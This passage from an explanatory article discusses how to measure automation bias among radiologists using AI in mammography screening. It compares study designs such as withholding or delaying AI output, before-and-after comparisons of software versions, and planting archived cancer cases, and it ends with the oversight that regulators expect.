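Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). After colleagues discussed the cases, 541 women were called back, and 204 of them had cancer. The other 873 accepted alerts had not led to a cancer diagnosis by the time of the analysis. If none of the women with those alerts or with the 1,156 rejected alerts had cancer, radiologists accepted 873 of 2,029 wrong alerts (43%), though follow-up could change this figure.

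Strictly speaking, those 873 changes are negative consultations. Most did little damage, since about 540 of the women's cases went no further than a discussion among colleagues. Asking for a discussion after an alert is also a reasonable precaution, because more than a third of the women called back because of an alert had cancer, compared with 15% of all women called back in the study.

The radiologists had some help from the AI even with their first answers. It had already labelled the most reassuring examinations "normal" in the worklist, so a missing label indicated that the AI had rated an examination as less reassuring. A cleaner design would hide every output until the radiologist had recorded an answer. But this would also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, as the veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's output were less influenced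 by it. To limit this effect, researchers could ask for a first impression in a random 1 in 20 cases, and tell the radiologist only once the case is open.

Pesapane recommends a simpler record, in which radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. He argues that after a year the notes will show where the program fails in that department. The notes would help find the program's weaknesses, but they would miss much automation bias, because a radiologist who glances at a "normal" label and moves on has not noticed any disagreement to record.

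### Withholding or delaying the output

Researchers can also run the AI on every patient and hide its output for a random selection. Once the true diagnoses are known, they can take the cases the AI got wrong and compare the error rates of clinicians who saw the output with those of clinicians who did not. The difference is the excess error rate in real practice. Random selection would have prevented the main problem in PRAIM, where radiologists decided when to use the AI. Hospitals have run experiments of this kind with older software, such as the randomised evaluation of an electronic alert for severe sepsis that Downing, Rolnick and colleagues published in 2019.

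The main obstacle in screening is the number of patients needed. Suppose six women in 1,000 have cancer, the AI misses 15% of the cancers, and radiologists catch 50% of those missed cancers when working without the AI but only 27% when working with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a large drop, researchers would need about 70 cancers missed by the AI in each group, or roughly 155,000 women in all. The experiment would be much easier where errors are common and specialists can soon check the diagnosis, as with emergency scans for bleeding inside the skull.

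Withholding the output is easy to justify when nobody knows whether the AI helps, because patients still receive standard care. It is harder to justify after a trial like MASAI has found higher sensitivity with AI. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by delaying the output instead, so that clinicians record a decision, then see the output and can revise the decision before it affects the patient. Researchers can then compare these first decisions with the final decisions of clinicians who saw the output immediately. The first decisions may still be a little careless, since the clinicians know they will see the output before finalizing them.

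### Comparing periods before and after a software change

Software updates create a natural experiment, because the new version makes different mistakes from the old one. Researchers can study this without withholding the AI from any patient. The German program had ten updates during the study, three of which changed its AI models.

However, a simple comparison of the two periods is weak evidence. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared a hospital's own alert software with a commercial replacement. The commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. Doctors may have become less patient with alerts, or the new alerts may have been less useful. New staff, different patients or a busier season can also change clinicians' decisions between two periods.

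Researchers can make the comparison more convincing by running both versions on all the cases from both periods. The old version will flag some cancers that the new one misses. If radiologists catch fewer of these cancers after the update, but just as many of those that both versions flag, the missing marks are the likely cause, because a general change in staff or workload should affect both types. The hospital has to keep a working copy of the old version. Few cancers will be of the first type, so several hospitals may have to pool their results.

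### Planting archived cases

Waiting for natural errors is slow, so researchers can plant old cases in the clinician's normal work. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms to study the effect of prevalence. To study automation bias, researchers would choose archived cancer cases that the hospital's current AI misses and place them in the worklist with the AI's real output. They would already know each true diagnosis and would not tell the radiologists which cases were tests.

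Planting a few cases in routine work would provide much more data on how clinicians respond to AI errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 400 mammograms a week, and researchers add one archived cancer that the AI missed. The cancer rate would rise only from 6 to about 8.5 cases per 1,000 examinations. But in 45 working weeks the radiologist would judge 45 planted cancers that the AI had missed, compared with about 16 that occurred naturally. Researchers would still need a baseline, which they could get, for example, by showing each archived case to some radiologists with the AI switched off. The AI would then have to be off for some real patients too, or radiologists could recognize the planted cases by its absence.

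Airports have done something similar for years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that security officers get little practice at finding them and almost no feedback. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer spots it, and gives the officer feedback (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, European Union rules require officers who find too few of these images to complete extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

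Officers at one European airport found 88% of the false weapons, but some may have been too easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 officers examined 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of weapons projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. An officer who learns to spot badly inserted images can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

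A complete archived mammogram would avoid badly inserted pictures, but other details could show that it is a test case. It might come from an older machine, lack earlier images or carry a name that isn't in the appointment system. Radiologists who compare notes might also recognise a case that several of them have seen.

Unlike researchers, airports plant items to keep officers alert as well as to measure their performance, so they give officers feedback. If radiologists learned about each planted cancer immediately, they might search "normal" mammograms more carefully. That would be good for patients, but the study would no longer measure how radiologists behave without such reminders. Researchers measuring ordinary behaviour should therefore wait until the end of the study to reveal the cases, although immediate feedback is better if a hospital wants to improve that behaviour.

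Planted cases are practical only where clinicians work from images or recordings without meeting the patient, as in radiology, pathology and ECG reading. A doctor on a ward would soon notice that a planted case had no real patient.

### Why not show a wrong output on a real patient?

Planting an archived case is safer than giving a false output about someone waiting for a diagnosis, because the archived patient has already been treated and a mistake in the experiment can't delay her care. The remaining risks are to other people. Reading a planted case takes a little of the radiologist's time (median reading times in PRAIM ranged from 16 to 99 seconds, depending on what the AI had found) and could tire or distract the radiologist before the next real patient. A suspicious result could take far more time if colleagues meet to discuss it. The hospital must also make sure that the false report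 never leads to a letter, a bill or an appointment.

Radiologists can agree in advance to receive occasional test cases without knowing when, as Evans's radiologists did. They may reasonably refuse if managers can use the results to discipline them, particularly as a few dozen cases are weak evidence about one person's performance. Reporting results only for the whole department would reduce that risk.

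Seeding a false "normal" into a real patient's AI output could hide a cancer, and seeding a false alarm could lead to a needless biopsy. Researchers could plan to correct the output before the radiologist signs the report, but the correction might fail or arrive too late, and the first answer might still influence the radiologist. Researchers also don't yet know the diagnosis of a patient who is still being examined, so they can't be sure the altered output is wrong. If they do know that the patient has cancer, they can't justify hiding it from her doctor.

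Withholding a real AI output is more defensible than falsifying it, because the clinician then works as clinicians did before the AI was introduced. Studying mistakes the AI makes on its own is safer still, because it would have produced the same wrong outputs for those patients without the study.

### Local tests and what regulators expect

In a July 2026 editorial on the British mammography trial, Paola Clauser proposed that each institution regularly test the AI it uses. According to Hall, the test would use a separate set of cases representative of the institution's own patients. A program can perform differently in a new hospital for reasons its users can't see. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that learned to recognise features of the hospital where it was developed instead of patients' symptoms.

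Clauser proposed the test because of automation bias, but it would show only how often the AI is wrong and on which kinds of case. A hospital would still need one of the designs above to find out how many of those errors its radiologists catch. The test set could supply cases for such a study, since any cancer that the current program misses could be used as a seeded error.

A local test can also fail to detect a modest decline. If a hospital tests its program on 100 cancers and the program misses 15, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a later result of 20 misses on a different set could easily be due to chance. Running the old and new versions on the same 100 cancers would make a change easier to detect, because the cases would be equally difficult.

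Regulators rely heavily on clinicians to catch what such tests miss. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably catch errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) likewise argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is unreliable, and suggest designing systems to support it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns in a brief that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes. Improving the AI could therefore reduce the share of its remaining errors that clinicians catch.

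A recommendation to review outputs doesn't require anyone to measure whether the review works. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. A supplier could try to meet that duty with a warning or a training course, but neither shows how often users accept wrong outputs. Regulators could ask for some of that evidence without requiring a new experiment, because software like the German safety net already records the radiologist's first answer, the alert and the final answer.
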